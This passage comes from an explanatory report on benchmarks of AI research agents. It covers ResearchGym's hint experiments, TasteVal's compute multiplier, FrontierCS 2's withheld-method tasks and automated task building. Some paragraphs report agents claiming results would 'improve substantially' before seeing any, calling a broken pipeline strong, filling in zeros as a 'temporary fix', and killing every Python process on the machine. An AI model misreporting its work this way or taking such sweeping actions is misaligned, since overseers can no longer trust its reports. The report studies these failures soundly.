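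Their explanation of the last step is also doubtful. They write that removing negative values avoids cancellation and so directly optimises CPD, but CPD was invented to count rises and falls separately. In a test on hospital records, *TIMING* found that Integrated Gradients had a CPD of 0.342 when it ranked readings by the size of their effect and 0.248 when it put supporting readings first. Keeping only supporting readings should therefore have lowered the agent's score. The step may have had no effect, since squares are never negative and there would have been nothing to remove.

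A more basic problem with the comparison is that CPD depends on the classifier as well as the explanation. If a classifier's answers change a lot when a few readings change, almost any explanation of it will get a high CPD. The published scores come from a small recurrent network, a type of model that reads a recording one moment at a time. The agent trained both a recurrent network and a convolutional one, which looks for short patterns, and combined the results. Some of its lead could therefore come from explaining different classifiers. Using a convolutional network didn't guarantee a high score, since another run used one and got only 0.180 with averages. Settling the question would require running plain Integrated Gradients on the agent's classifiers.

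The path to the final score is odd too. The team presents the run as a case of steady, disciplined improvement over 13 attempts. These are some of the scores along the way:

| Time into the run | CPD with averages | CPD with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h 57 min | 0.231 | 0.333 |
| 5 h 55 min | 0.103 | 0.590 |
| 6 h 44 min | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 7 h 32 min | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 8 h 10 min | 0.126 | 0.111 |
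| 9 h 21 min | 0.589 | 0.525 |

The score with averages mostly got worse for two and a half hours, then more than quadrupled in the last evaluation. One earlier version had beaten the baseline with zeros but done very badly with averages. The search seems to have failed repeatedly and then found or fixed something near the end. Late breakthroughs are common in research and no less real, but a sudden jump is a good reason to look closely at what changed between the last two evaluations.

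The team searched the literature for earlier versions of the agent's method and found that explaining a decision by comparing it with the alternatives goes back to at least 2022. Two papers from late 2025 apply similar ideas, one of them to Integrated Gradients. The team found no earlier work with the agent's exact combination of steps, and the agent made no web searches during the run. They call this convergent discovery. The agent may well have put the combination together itself, but it could have learned the central idea in training.

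Finally, the agent tested its method on only one of the seven datasets in the task. This run doesn't show whether the method would also do well on Boiler, where the withheld method has its largest advantage. A human author with this result would need several more weeks of work before publishing it.

### How much 15 runs can show

Best@3 was almost twice the mean in this experiment (0.76 against 0.39) because the runs varied so much. The measure favours erratic agents. An agent that scores 90, 0 and 0 gets a higher best@3 than one that scores 80 every time, though most people would rather use the second.

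Repeating runs is still a sensible way to use an unreliable agent. If each run independently has a chance p of beating the baseline, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1/15 and three runs, this is about 19%, which fits the one task in five where the agent succeeded. Identifying the successful run was easy here because the grader scored every run on the final test. With a new problem, the user would have to choose a run using other data, and might choose wrongly.

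The figure of 1 in 15, or 6.7%, is very imprecise. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 32%, so the result is compatible with an agent that beats the baseline once in several hundred attempts and with one that does so almost every third time. An agent with a true success rate of 32% would still have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once in 15 runs, and an agent with a rate of 0.2% would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

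Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 15 runs as independent attempts at similar problems. The runs are three attempts at each of five very different problems, and an agent that can solve one may have no chance at another. The sample for estimating how the agent would do on a new paper is therefore only five papers, and one success in five gives an interval from 0.5% to 72%.

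GPT-5 in this scaffold did not reliably beat published baselines, and the result is hard to reconcile with a success rate of one half. The experiment is much less useful for comparing agents. If a newer model beat the baseline in four of 15 runs, it would have four times as many successes as GPT-5, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time between two equally good agents. The newer model would need seven successes to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

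With 100 runs and seven successes, the interval would narrow to between 3% and 14%. At up to 12 hours each, those runs would take up to 50 days on one GPU and would still cover only five research problems.

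## Is the failure in the idea or in the execution?

An agent that scores below the baseline may have had a poor idea or carried out a good one badly, and the score is the same either way. Garikaparthi and colleagues told their GPT-5 agent the withheld idea to find out which problem was holding it back. In separate experiments, they gave it more time and money, and a tool for running several jobs at once.

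### Telling the agent the withheld idea

The hint was a short description of the withheld method's core idea, with no code, settings or other details. If scores rose a lot, the team reasoned, the agent's main weakness had been choosing what to try. If they stayed low, the weakness lay in programming, debugging and checking results. The agent made one run per task with the hint. The table compares normalized scores and the share of sub-tasks completed:

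| Task | Score without hint, mean of 3 | Score without hint, best of 3 | Score with hint, 1 run | Completed without hint | Completed with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 17% | 17% |
| Materials | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 28% | 83% |
| Retrieval | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 26% | 43% |
| Time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | none | 29% | 71% |
| Replay | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 33% | 67% |
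| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 26.5% | 56.2% |

The team concluded that execution limited the agent more than ideas did, because the agent still failed to beat the baselines when it was given an idea that beats them. But a single run with the hint is best compared with an average run without it, and on that comparison the hint raised the score by about a third and doubled the share of sub-tasks completed. If the run with the hint is instead compared with the best of three runs without it, the hint seems to have made results worse. Runs on the same task differ so much that five are too few to settle the question, and what happened during each run is more informative than the averages.

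In continual learning, the task description had already pointed the agent to LoRA, so the hint added only SD-LoRA's split into directions and strengths. The agent built a version of this and froze the old directions, as SD-LoRA does. Its accuracy was 78.52%, slightly below the 80.42% of the best run without the hint and far below SD-LoRA's 88.01%. Even the 78.52% may overstate how well it did, because the agent ran out of money after "5 of 10 tasks". These are presumably the ten batches of categories, in which case the agent may have had to tell apart only 50 categories instead of 100.

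The materials task shows the largest rise, from a best of 0.49 without the hint to 0.83 with it, but the idea contributed little. The score rose because the run with the hint finished both datasets, which no run without it had done. On each dataset, it scored lower than the best run without the hint, with 67.5 against 83.25 on the materials-science abstracts and 75.7 against 82.31 on the fuel-cell papers. The agent also skipped the hard part of the method, which was training a detector for materials terms, and instead added chemical formulas and material names to an existing vocabulary. It then spent much of its budget dealing with incompatible software libraries.

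The agent followed the hint more closely in the retrieval task, but it finished only the Flickr half of the primary test. The 0.93 in the table matches its image-to-text score on that half alone. The agent apparently started from CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. Without adaptation, CLIP finds the right caption for 80.2% of the Flickr pictures and the right picture for 61.5% of the captions. The withheld method raises these figures to 82.4% and 64.8%, while the agent's version reached 80.6% and 62.3%. So the agent had the right idea but achieved only about a fifth of the published gain.

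In the time-series task, the agent wrote a close copy of the withheld method. Its CPD was 0.311 with averages and 0.524 with zeros, below both the published method and plain Integrated Gradients. The grader rejected this run because of misplaced files. Had its results counted, the normalized score would have been about 0.77, better than the average without the hint. The low CPD may be partly due to the classifier.

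The replay task went worst. The plan described the withheld method accurately, but the agent's generative model never produced any memories, and the store for them was empty at every checkpoint. The simulated leg collected a reward of 71, against 4,102 for the withheld method. The empty store can't fully explain the low score, because soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that uses only real memories, scores 2,033 in the source paper. Something in the ordinary part of the agent's program was probably broken too.

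In the last three of these tasks, the agent understood the idea but fell well short of the published result, which is good evidence that execution held it back. This is not evidence that the agent's own ideas were good enough. Beating the baseline takes both a good idea and a working program, so supplying one may not help if the other is missing. The team did not test the agent's ideas by having a skilled engineer implement them and seeing whether they beat the baseline. In their notes on continual learning, they name ideas as the primary bottleneck, contrary to their general conclusion.

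The agents with the hint also had less time in practice. The four hinted runs with reported times spent their entire $10 in about three to five hours, whereas the average run without the hint spent less than $5. Without the hint, the best continual-learning run made its breakthrough in the sixth hour and the successful time-series run made its breakthrough after nine hours, by which time the hinted agents had run out of money.

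### Nearly the same ideas, very different scores

The records of the ordinary runs are better evidence about execution, because the agents kept proposing much the same idea on a given task under different names and acronyms. The earlier continual learning example, where every run combined LoRA with a penalty against forgetting, was typical. In retrieval, every method adjusted the model to make its matches more confident, which several baselines already did. Four of the five time-series methods that the team compared were variants of Integrated Gradients, and all three materials methods used hand-written rules to keep chemical terms whole.

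Such small differences can hardly explain why the three continual-learning runs ended so far apart. Even the best run was stuck at about 12% of the baseline's accuracy for five hours. Then the agent kept the same basic idea but fixed a numerical fault in how it merged LoRA corrections into the network, and accuracy rose to 93% of the baseline's. Execution therefore explains most of the difference between a failed run and a decent one. The smaller difference between a decent run and the withheld method could still come from the idea.

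The agents seldom looked for a better idea, so they had little chance of finding one. Their instructions were to survey the literature before settling on a method, but they rarely searched the web. When a continual-learning method scored in the 20s or 30s and the baselines scored in the 80s or 90s, the agents adjusted the method's settings instead of asking whether the approach was wrong.

The agents were also bad at noticing that an experiment had crashed. In a continual-learning run with Claude Code, the log of a training job stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and noted that its timestamp hadn't changed. It decided that the output was probably buffered and kept waiting, though the job had crashed. In another run, the agent tried to stop some duplicate processes with a command that stops every Python program on the machine, including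 the agent.

Agents often predicted success without testing for it. During the replay run with the hint, the agent wrote that its returns "should improve substantially" when they were near zero. Later it called its pipeline strong when its average reward was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. It made both statements after changing code or launching a job, before it had results. A quick attempt to reproduce a baseline would have shown that the program didn't work, but agents often skipped this check.

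Some decisions are hard to classify as either ideas or execution. Training the detector in the original materials paper required first collecting thousands of documents and building a dataset of materials terms. The agents never attempted anything like this. They may not have thought of it, or they may have thought it too much work for 12 hours. The run with the hint makes the second explanation more likely, since that agent knew about the detector and still took the shortcut. An agent that can't reliably carry out a large project has good reason to choose a small idea, so weak execution can look like a lack of imagination.

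### More time and more jobs at once

Extra time did not solve these problems. Scores usually stopped improving after about nine hours, and the agents spent much of the remaining time on retries, debugging and experiments similar to those they had already run.

The team partly blames the length of the runs. Once the conversation approached 140,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the agent wrote itself a summary and continued from that. The team set this limit because, in trial runs, the agent forgot more and made up more beyond 150,000 tokens. But the summaries tended to leave out important details, including what the agent had already tried.

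Resuming the best run on each task with a second budget brought no gain either, but this was a limited test. In the best continual-learning run, the agent had already fixed its serious bug. The two weaker runs had more to gain from extra time, but they were not resumed.

The team also gave the agent a tool to start, check and cancel background jobs, which in principle let it test several ideas at once. But with it, the agent's normalized score averaged 0.13, a third of the ordinary average, and it got a usable primary score only in continual learning. In the replay task, it started three jobs, saw empty logs and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. It never noticed that the jobs were writing their results to a different folder from the one the grader read, and it filled in zeros as a "temporary fix".

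These runs are weaker evidence against parallel work than the average suggests. The time-series run failed during setup, before the agent had started any parallel jobs, and the retrieval run got stuck on missing files and models. Such failures occurred in ordinary runs too, and one run per task is too few to tell how many the new tool caused. The replay run is the best example of real harm, because with a single job running in the foreground, the agent would probably have seen the output and found the problem sooner.

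### Same ideas, different programmers

Another way to separate ideas from execution is to have one model propose experiments and another carry them out. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* with two problems: training a small language model faster, and improving an algorithm that teaches a model mathematics by rewarding correct answers. One model described 50 ideas in words, and a second turned each description into code.

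On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet wrote the code. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, only 42% did. On the other problem, the figures were 90% and 78%. The system did not repair programs that crashed, so the gap might be smaller for an agent that can debug. Even so, scores that depend this much on which model writes the code are weak evidence about the ideas, unless the same model implements all of them.

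Judging proposals without running them avoids the programming, but researchers can disagree about which proposal is better, and the one they prefer might still fail. Anthropic uses TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, to measure whether a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with those preferences only 77% of the time. In *rTaste* (2026), a model proposes and ranks five small experiments, and a separate program attempts all five. The experiment that auditors valued most was the model's first choice more often than chance would predict.

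### Measuring only the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose a series of experiments, using the results of each to choose the next. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent that uses Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The researcher can't run experiments or see the code. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model that would have written faulty training code can still be judged on whether its experiment was worth running.

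The eight tasks all come from AI research and development. The team wrote them from scratch and keeps them secret, but published a similar example. In it, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts good text in all nine languages. Each attempt can use one H100, a data-centre GPU, for up to 40 hours of compute time within 120 hours of elapsed time.

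For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, and at least two attempted each task. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the literature beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard.

The main measure is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach score s / GPU hours the model needed to reach score s

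Here s is the worse of the two final scores, and whoever got it counts as having used all 40 hours. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 4 hours, it is 4/40 = 0.1. Each model makes six runs per task, and the team takes a geometric mean over the runs and then over the tasks. For the newest models, the team first compares the model with Claude Opus 5.0 and then multiplies by Opus 5.0's ratio to the experts, because a direct comparison with the experts would give no credit for results beyond the experts' best.

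Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiments as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because there are few tasks and results differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the result. The comparison also favors the experts, because it sets the model's typical run against the best of several human attempts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

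This is a much fairer comparison with people than a published score provides, since the experts had the same time, computing power and programmer. It also helps to explain the older ResearchGym results. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the Claude Code runs there, had a multiplier of only 0.14 on the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn report it separately, meaning that the experts needed about a seventh of the computing time to match it. This was despite a newer and stronger model writing its code. GPT-5 also tended to stall, and only 21% of its runs improved their test score after the first 30 GPU hours. The 2025 models were therefore weak at choosing experiments as well as at programming.

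*MLS-Bench* (2026) found a similar weakness in models from early 2026. When five agents could choose how to divide their computing budget among trial runs, only one did better than under a fixed schedule.

By late 2026, the best model no longer had this weakness on TasteVal's tasks. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months, and a withheld-method task rewards the final score. The experts' results may also be easier to beat than a published method. An expert had 40 GPU hours on an unfamiliar task, whereas a paper such as *SD-LoRA* reports results from as much work as its authors wanted to do. We therefore can't infer from a multiplier of 2.3 how often Opus 5.5 would beat a withheld method.

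The models did not succeed on TasteVal by inventing new methods either. The team had a model sort 540 final submissions into four groups: tuned versions of a known recipe, combinations of known parts, methods with at least one structurally changed part, and methods with a part found nowhere in the literature. No submission from the models or the experts fell into the last group. SD-LoRA would probably belong in the third, since it changes the structure of LoRA. Only 8% of the experts' submissions were in that group, and no model before GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one in 30 there. Models of GPT-5's generation therefore rarely made the kind of change that a withheld method usually consists of, even when someone else wrote the code.

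Separating the researcher from the programmer does not seem to distort the results. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed a coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the coding agent was also Opus 4.8, this comparison can't show how much a better programmer would help a weaker researcher.

Experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. In the transcripts the team reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Such checks matter on the ResearchGym tasks because the gaps are narrow.

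At least some of the models' caution seems to come from having time to think. The team tested a scaffold that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Opus often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, along with the conditions under which it would stop the experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38%, but the uncertainty interval includes zero.

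TasteVal and ResearchGym both make research easier by providing a reliable score to improve. In a variant of four TasteVal tasks, the models were told that a hidden score existed but not how the grader computed it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, although with four tasks these drops could be due to chance. Both models almost always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. The experts worked with the real metric, so their results might also have been worse without it.

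## Scores against the deleted code

TasteVal tested late-2026 models on choosing experiments, but it has no withheld methods. In October 2026, Mang and colleagues tested models of the same generation on FrontierCS 2, a benchmark of 48 withheld-method tasks from 13 areas of computer science. To pass a task, an agent has to beat the withheld method, whereas ResearchGym counted a win over the older baselines as an improvement. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 12 agents, passed 28 of the 48 tasks.

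### The authors' code sets the bar

The team runs the code it deleted from the authors' repository on the same workloads as the agent's replacement. A workload is a single job to measure, such as running a database query or generating a video clip. The reference score is therefore a new measurement, whereas ResearchGym took its reference scores from the papers.

This matters most for speed, which depends on the machine as well as the method. Garikaparthi and colleagues had to drop *SURGEON* for that reason. But Mang and colleagues can use papers about speed because they measure the speed of each paper's original code again during each agent's run.

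Their tasks cover much more of computer science as a result. Nine are about databases and nine about machine learning, and the others range from network hardware and cryptography to robotics and DNA sequence matching. Two thirds of the tasks need no GPU. The source papers date from 2008 to 2026. All six tasks on software for running machine-learning models come from papers that members of the benchmark team co-wrote. The team presumably knows that code well enough to delete the right lines, but tasks chosen this way are not a random sample of the field.

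One task, an original codebreaking challenge, has no deleted code. It is based on learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small errors. The agent attacks 200 public examples, and any secret that meets the published conditions counts as a solution. Because the examples are public, the task has no held-out test.

In the team's first benchmark, *FrontierCS* (2025), models wrote a program for each of 156 problem statements. They often settled for code that worked instead of looking for a better algorithm. In the new version, the agent starts with a working repository and can measure each change and try again.

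### Making a video generator faster

The team's running example is a video generation task. Many video generators start from random noise and clean it up over a series of steps. At each step, the model compares every small piece of the video with every other piece, which helps keep details such as a face consistent from frame to frame. This comparison, called attention, takes most of the computing time. Doubling the number of pieces quadruples the number of comparisons.

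*SVG-EAR* (2026) describes a way to avoid some of this work. The method groups similar pieces into clusters, so that comparing one cluster with another gives a block of comparisons. It computes some blocks exactly and estimates the rest from the cluster averages, which is quicker but less accurate. For exact computation, it chooses the blocks where the estimate would have the largest error relative to the block's size, until it reaches a fixed limit on computation.

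To find those blocks cheaply, the method lets the average piece of the first cluster stand in for all the others in it. It then estimates the error of a block as

Σⱼ (e^xⱼ − e^x̄)²

and divides by the size of the block. Here xⱼ measures how well the average piece of the first cluster matches piece j of the second cluster, and x̄ is its match with the second cluster's average. Suppose the second cluster has two pieces. If their matches are 0.9 and 1.1, the average is 1 and the error is about 0.15. If they are 0 and 2, the average is still 1 but the error is about 25, so this block should be computed exactly.

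Mang and colleagues deleted the code for this contribution. The deleted functions are still declared, and the rest of the program still calls them, so the agent finds a video generator with a hole in it. Its replacement has to meet two conditions on every hidden test clip:

- It may take at most 0.96 times as long as the authors' code. If their code needs 700 seconds for a clip, the agent's version has to finish within 672.
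- The picture quality has to stay within fixed bands around that of the authors' code. There are three measures of quality: PSNR compares videos pixel by pixel, SSIM compares local patterns of light and contrast, and LPIPS uses a neural network to approximate how different two pictures look to people.

The speed condition means that an agent could not pass by restoring the authors' code exactly, even if it remembered every line from training.

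### Five hours and one final patch

The agent has five hours for each task and can submit patches, which are sets of changes to the repository, at any point. A separate program, the judge, runs each patch on a development suite and returns a score. The agent never sees the judge's evaluation code, the authors' deleted code or the final suite of held-out workloads. When the run ends, only one final patch counts, and the judge scores it on the final suite.

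This is stricter than ResearchGym, where agents could run the grader as often as they liked on the test that decided their score. An agent in FrontierCS 2 can still tune its program to the development suite, but it then risks a worse result on the final one. It also has to choose which patch to submit, which can be hard because development scores fluctuate. The judge gives a patch zero whenever it fails a correctness or quality check, and most runs that fall to zero after a positive score recover later. If time runs out before a run recovers, the agent may submit a broken patch unless it goes back to an earlier one.

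How much an agent can experiment varies a lot between tasks. Just over half of the tasks allow 100 scored submissions. The video task allows 25, plus 15 hours of GPU time for the agent's own tests. Clips seem to take ten minutes or more to generate, so the agent can make at most about 90 full clips in that time. Tasks that involve training models on GPUs have much tighter limits. One task, on teaching language-model agents by trial and error, allows half an hour on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, and three scored submissions. The agent can't try a dozen small variations in that time, so it has to choose its few experiments well.

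Judging can take more computing power than the research. For the video task, the team allows up to 364 GPU hours to score one run's submissions, about 24 times the agent's limit. The final evaluation of another task, on scheduling requests from AI agents, can run for up to 30 hours. Measuring the reference score instead of copying it therefore takes a lot of computing power, though these figures are limits and actual use may be much lower.

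### Twenty-eight passes in 48 tasks

Each agent made one run per task. Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and every other agent passed fewer than half. Together, the other 11 agents passed only four tasks that Opus 5.5 failed. No agent passed any of the 16 hardest tasks.

If the 48 tasks were a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's pass rate would be 43% to 72%. This is much narrower than GPT-5's interval on ResearchGym, mostly because there are 48 problems instead of five. A few tasks are related (three come from one software library and two from one database paper), so the true uncertainty is slightly larger.

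Luck within each run adds to the uncertainty about the agent's ability on these particular tasks. If Opus 5.5 ran every task a second time, its total could easily differ by a few passes, and in the worst case by about seven. With one run per task, we can't directly tell which of its 28 passes it could repeat.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the leaderboard has since grown to 20 models. Opus 5.5 still leads with 28 passes, Gemini 4 Carbon has 26, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 24 and GPT-6 Astra has 22. Faisal also gives Gemini 4 Argon 26 passes, but it was one of the original 12 agents and passed fewer than half of the tasks then, so either the team has rerun it or the figure is wrong.

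Even Opus 5.5's lead over Astra is not conclusive. Both attempted the same tasks, so only tasks that one passed and the other failed can show which is better. If Astra's 22 passes come from the original evaluation, at most four were on tasks that Opus 5.5 failed. Depending on how many there were, two equally good agents would differ by six or more passes 3% to 18% of the time.

The comparison is also between whole agents. Most models ran in their maker's own scaffold, and their reasoning-effort settings ranged from "high" to "max". The provider of Gemini 4 Argon refused two of its runs, and the team counted both as failures. More runs would help settle the ranking, but Faisal puts the cost of one full evaluation of Opus 5.5 at about $1,000 for the model and $400 for computing, so three runs per task would cost over $4,000 for this agent alone.

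The 58% pass rate is far above the result in ResearchGym, where GPT-5 beat the best baseline in one run out of 15. Some of the difference is surely progress, since the newer models are about a year ahead and had less time. But the tasks also differ. Many FrontierCS 2 tasks reward speed, and researchers often release code that demonstrates an idea without tuning every part of it. A skilled programmer can sometimes beat such code with the same idea and better engineering. ResearchGym tasks were usually scored on the accuracy of a trained model, which careful programming alone seldom improves.

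### Nearly passing

To pass, the agent's code must beat the authors' code on every metric and every held-out workload. Most runs that beat the authors' code on the combined final score still failed to beat it on at least one metric or workload. Faisal reports that on one task, Opus 5.5 had the best overall score but failed on two of 24 test articles.

If an agent's method has a 97% chance of succeeding on each of 24 workloads, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding on all of them is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. Requiring success on every workload is reasonable, because an average can hide a program that is fast on easy inputs and useless on hard ones. But a table of passes doesn't distinguish an agent that fails on one workload in 24 from an agent that never gets its code to run.

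Mang and colleagues therefore recommend a second measure, the FrontierCS capability index. It uses item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. When many students answer many exam questions, these methods can estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, because a hard question is one that even able students tend to miss. Here the agents are the students and the metrics are the questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, had used a similar approach to put models and whole benchmarks on one scale.

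In the team's model, the chance that a run beats a metric is

1 / (1 + e^(−(S + L − D)/10))

where S is the agent's strength, D is the difficulty of the metric, and L is how far this run lands above or below the agent's usual level. An agent whose strength equals the difficulty has an even chance in an average run. An agent ten points stronger has a 73% chance, and one twenty points stronger has 88%. The scale has no natural zero, so the team set it at the strength of an older model, Kimi K2.7.

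The same L applies to all the metrics in a run, since a good idea or a bad bug tends to affect several of them. Its standard deviation is about 20 points, which is large enough that, when an agent and a metric are evenly matched, a run one standard deviation better than usual has an 88% chance of success and a run one standard deviation worse has a 12% chance. Not all of this variation is luck. An agent may be better at cryptography than its average strength suggests, and with one run per task the model can't separate that from a lucky run.

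A task's difficulty is the strength an agent would need to pass it half the time. This is higher than the difficulty of a typical metric in the task, because the agent must beat every metric at once to pass. If a task has two metrics, each as difficult as the agent is strong, the agent has about a 35% chance of passing. The median task's difficulty is roughly equal to Opus 5.5's strength.

The index also uses how far each run scored above or below the reference. If a run scores above the reference but fails a metric, the model counts it only as level with the reference or better, so an agent can't make up for poor picture quality by being very fast. For the 16 tasks that no agent passed, the estimated difficulty depends on these margins and on assumptions about how widely difficulties vary, so it is less certain than for the other tasks.

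The leading models are even closer on the index than in the count of passes. Faisal gives 51.3 for Opus 5.5, 51.0 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50.7 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 0.6-point gap between Opus and Sonnet means 6% better odds of beating any given metric, which is far too small a difference to detect with 48 tasks.

It is harder to say what 51 points means outside the benchmark. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares Epoch's index, which has the same problem, with the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. A time horizon expresses an AI's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people. Epoch's index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity like this, but that also makes its numbers harder to interpret. Likewise, a laboratory can't use the FrontierCS index to work out how many weeks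 of a researcher's work an agent would save.

### A lookup, a circuit and a video

In three case studies, Mang and colleagues read the agents' code to find differences that the scores did not reflect. One covers private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database record without revealing to the operator which one it was. One simple way is to download the whole database, so the research problem is to send less data. Several agents beat the authors' code, but one cut far more bytes per lookup than the others. This is probably the run that Faisal describes, in which an agent used two checksums to make lookups 27% smaller. That saving could matter more to someone running such a service than anything else about the result, but it counts as one pass, just as the smaller savings do, and the final score did not set it apart either.

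The second case is a circuit that decides which packet of data a network device should send next. It keeps the packets' priorities in a tree of counters, and it is scored on speed. Opus 5.5's circuit had the shortest clock period on the largest tree tested, with 4,096 priorities, and came first. But it used more lookup tables, the small building blocks of a reprogrammable chip, than any other passing circuit at that size, and its design does not extend to trees as large as the original was built for. Gemini 4 Argon's circuit stayed close to the original in size and memory layout. An engineer with a nearly full chip might well prefer it, but size does not affect the score.

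Part of the speed came from moving the counters into registers, which are fast storage next to the logic. Other agents did the same and ended up slower than the published circuit on the largest tree, so this can't be the whole explanation. As with the LoRA variants in ResearchGym, the same broad idea led to very different results.

The capability index would not have reflected the circuit's size, because it uses only what the judge measures. The team suggests that benchmarks report such drawbacks alongside the pass result. A benchmark builder could also make size a condition for passing, but each added condition would exclude designs that some users would accept.

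In the video task, the pass rule was too strict on at least one good result. No agent passed, though most runs were faster than the authors' code on every clip. GPT-6 Astra came closest. It kept the general design of exact and estimated blocks but changed how the program sets its budget. The authors' method predicts the error of its estimates, while Astra's version measures it. Every few steps, it computes exact attention for a few pieces of the video and checks how large the error would be under several budgets. Each part of the model then uses the smallest budget that keeps the error under a limit.

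Astra also corrected a bias that remained in the paper's estimates, possibly the one in the example above. For matches of 0 and 2, the true average of e^x is about 4.2, but e^x at the average match is only 2.7. Because e^x curves upward, estimates from a cluster average are too low whenever the matches within the cluster differ.

Astra's code generated every clip faster than the deleted code, and on average its videos were closer to what full attention would have produced. The run failed because two clips fell outside the quality bands. Someone who wanted faster video generation would probably still want to see Astra's code. The failure also suggests that a method that adjusts its own budget may cut too much computation on an unusual clip, which the average would not show.

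### The hole shows where to look

Developing a new method starts with deciding which part of a system to change. *SVG-EAR* identified the choice of blocks as a weak point in video generators and worked on that instead of the number of cleaning steps or the size of the model. In FrontierCS 2, the agent doesn't have to work this out. The program calls functions that have no working code, and their names, inputs and outputs show the agent what kind of code belongs there. Kim and colleagues had already found that agents can often fill in a single missing function without reading the paper.

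Faisal goes too far in writing that the agents rebuild known contributions instead of inventing new ones, because an exact rebuild would not beat the original. Astra's way of measuring the error is a real change to the published method, and the large saving in private lookups came from a change to the scheme itself. But the agents' ideas are about a component that somebody else has picked out. A good result is evidence that an agent can improve a known part of a system, and much weaker evidence that it would have found the part worth improving.

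Leaving the calls in place has the advantage that the authors' code fits back into the hole exactly. Their code and the agent's therefore run inside the same program, and any difference between them comes from what the agent wrote. If the builders had also removed the calls and other traces, as Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to do, the agent would have had more freedom to change other things, making it harder to tell whether a faster program had a better method or just a better way of loading its data.

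The codebreaking task is the exception, since it has no hole to fill and the agent has to find its own line of attack.

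## Building tasks automatically with reimplemented methods

ResearchGym has only five tasks, largely because Garikaparthi and colleagues cleaned every repository by hand and matched every grader to the paper's own evaluation. That is far too few to train agents on. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generates research tasks by program to provide the many worked examples that agents need for training.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Forge*, handed the whole job to language models. Their system turns a paper into a task, reimplements the paper's method to get a reference score, and checks the result. It has produced 210 tasks in 18 fields, including robotics, chemistry and quantitative finance. Only six of the first 180 are about machine learning. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and uses the improvement to go further.)

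### Three agents and what each may see

An author agent reads the paper and writes the task. It produces the instructions, the grader, a program that generates the data, and a simple working program called the starting solution, which the research agent will try to improve. It also prepares a development set for the research agent to test on and a held-out test for the final score. The two sets must differ in some stated way, such as the settings of a simulation, so a random split is not enough.

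A reviewer agent then judges whether someone could understand the task from the supplied materials and whether the grader measures what the instructions specify. Automated checks run alongside this review, for example to confirm that score differences are larger than the variation between repeated measurements.

Once the task has passed, a reproducer agent implements the paper's method under the same computing limits that the research agents will have. Its score on the held-out test becomes the reference score, which must beat the starting solution's score to show that improvement is possible. The reviewer agent reads the reproducer's report before a final test of the whole task.

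| Agent | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The paper | – |
| Reviewer | Instructions, code, results of checks, reproducer's report | The author agent's conversation |
| Reproducer | The paper, instructions, development data, grader | The author agent's version of the method, the construction history, the held-out test, the target score |
| Research agent | Instructions, starting solution, development data, grader | The paper, the reimplemented method, the held-out test |

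The author agent makes its own version of the method for early checks. The reproducer cannot see this version, so it has to work from the paper. However, all three agents used Claude Opus 5 in the main run, so they may well share misunderstandings even though they ran in separate conversations. The team did not test how much each role contributes.

This design avoids having to remove a method from its authors' code, because the agents write the task's code from scratch. The instructions can still contain hints, since whoever writes them has read the paper.

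### From 10,800 papers to 210 tasks

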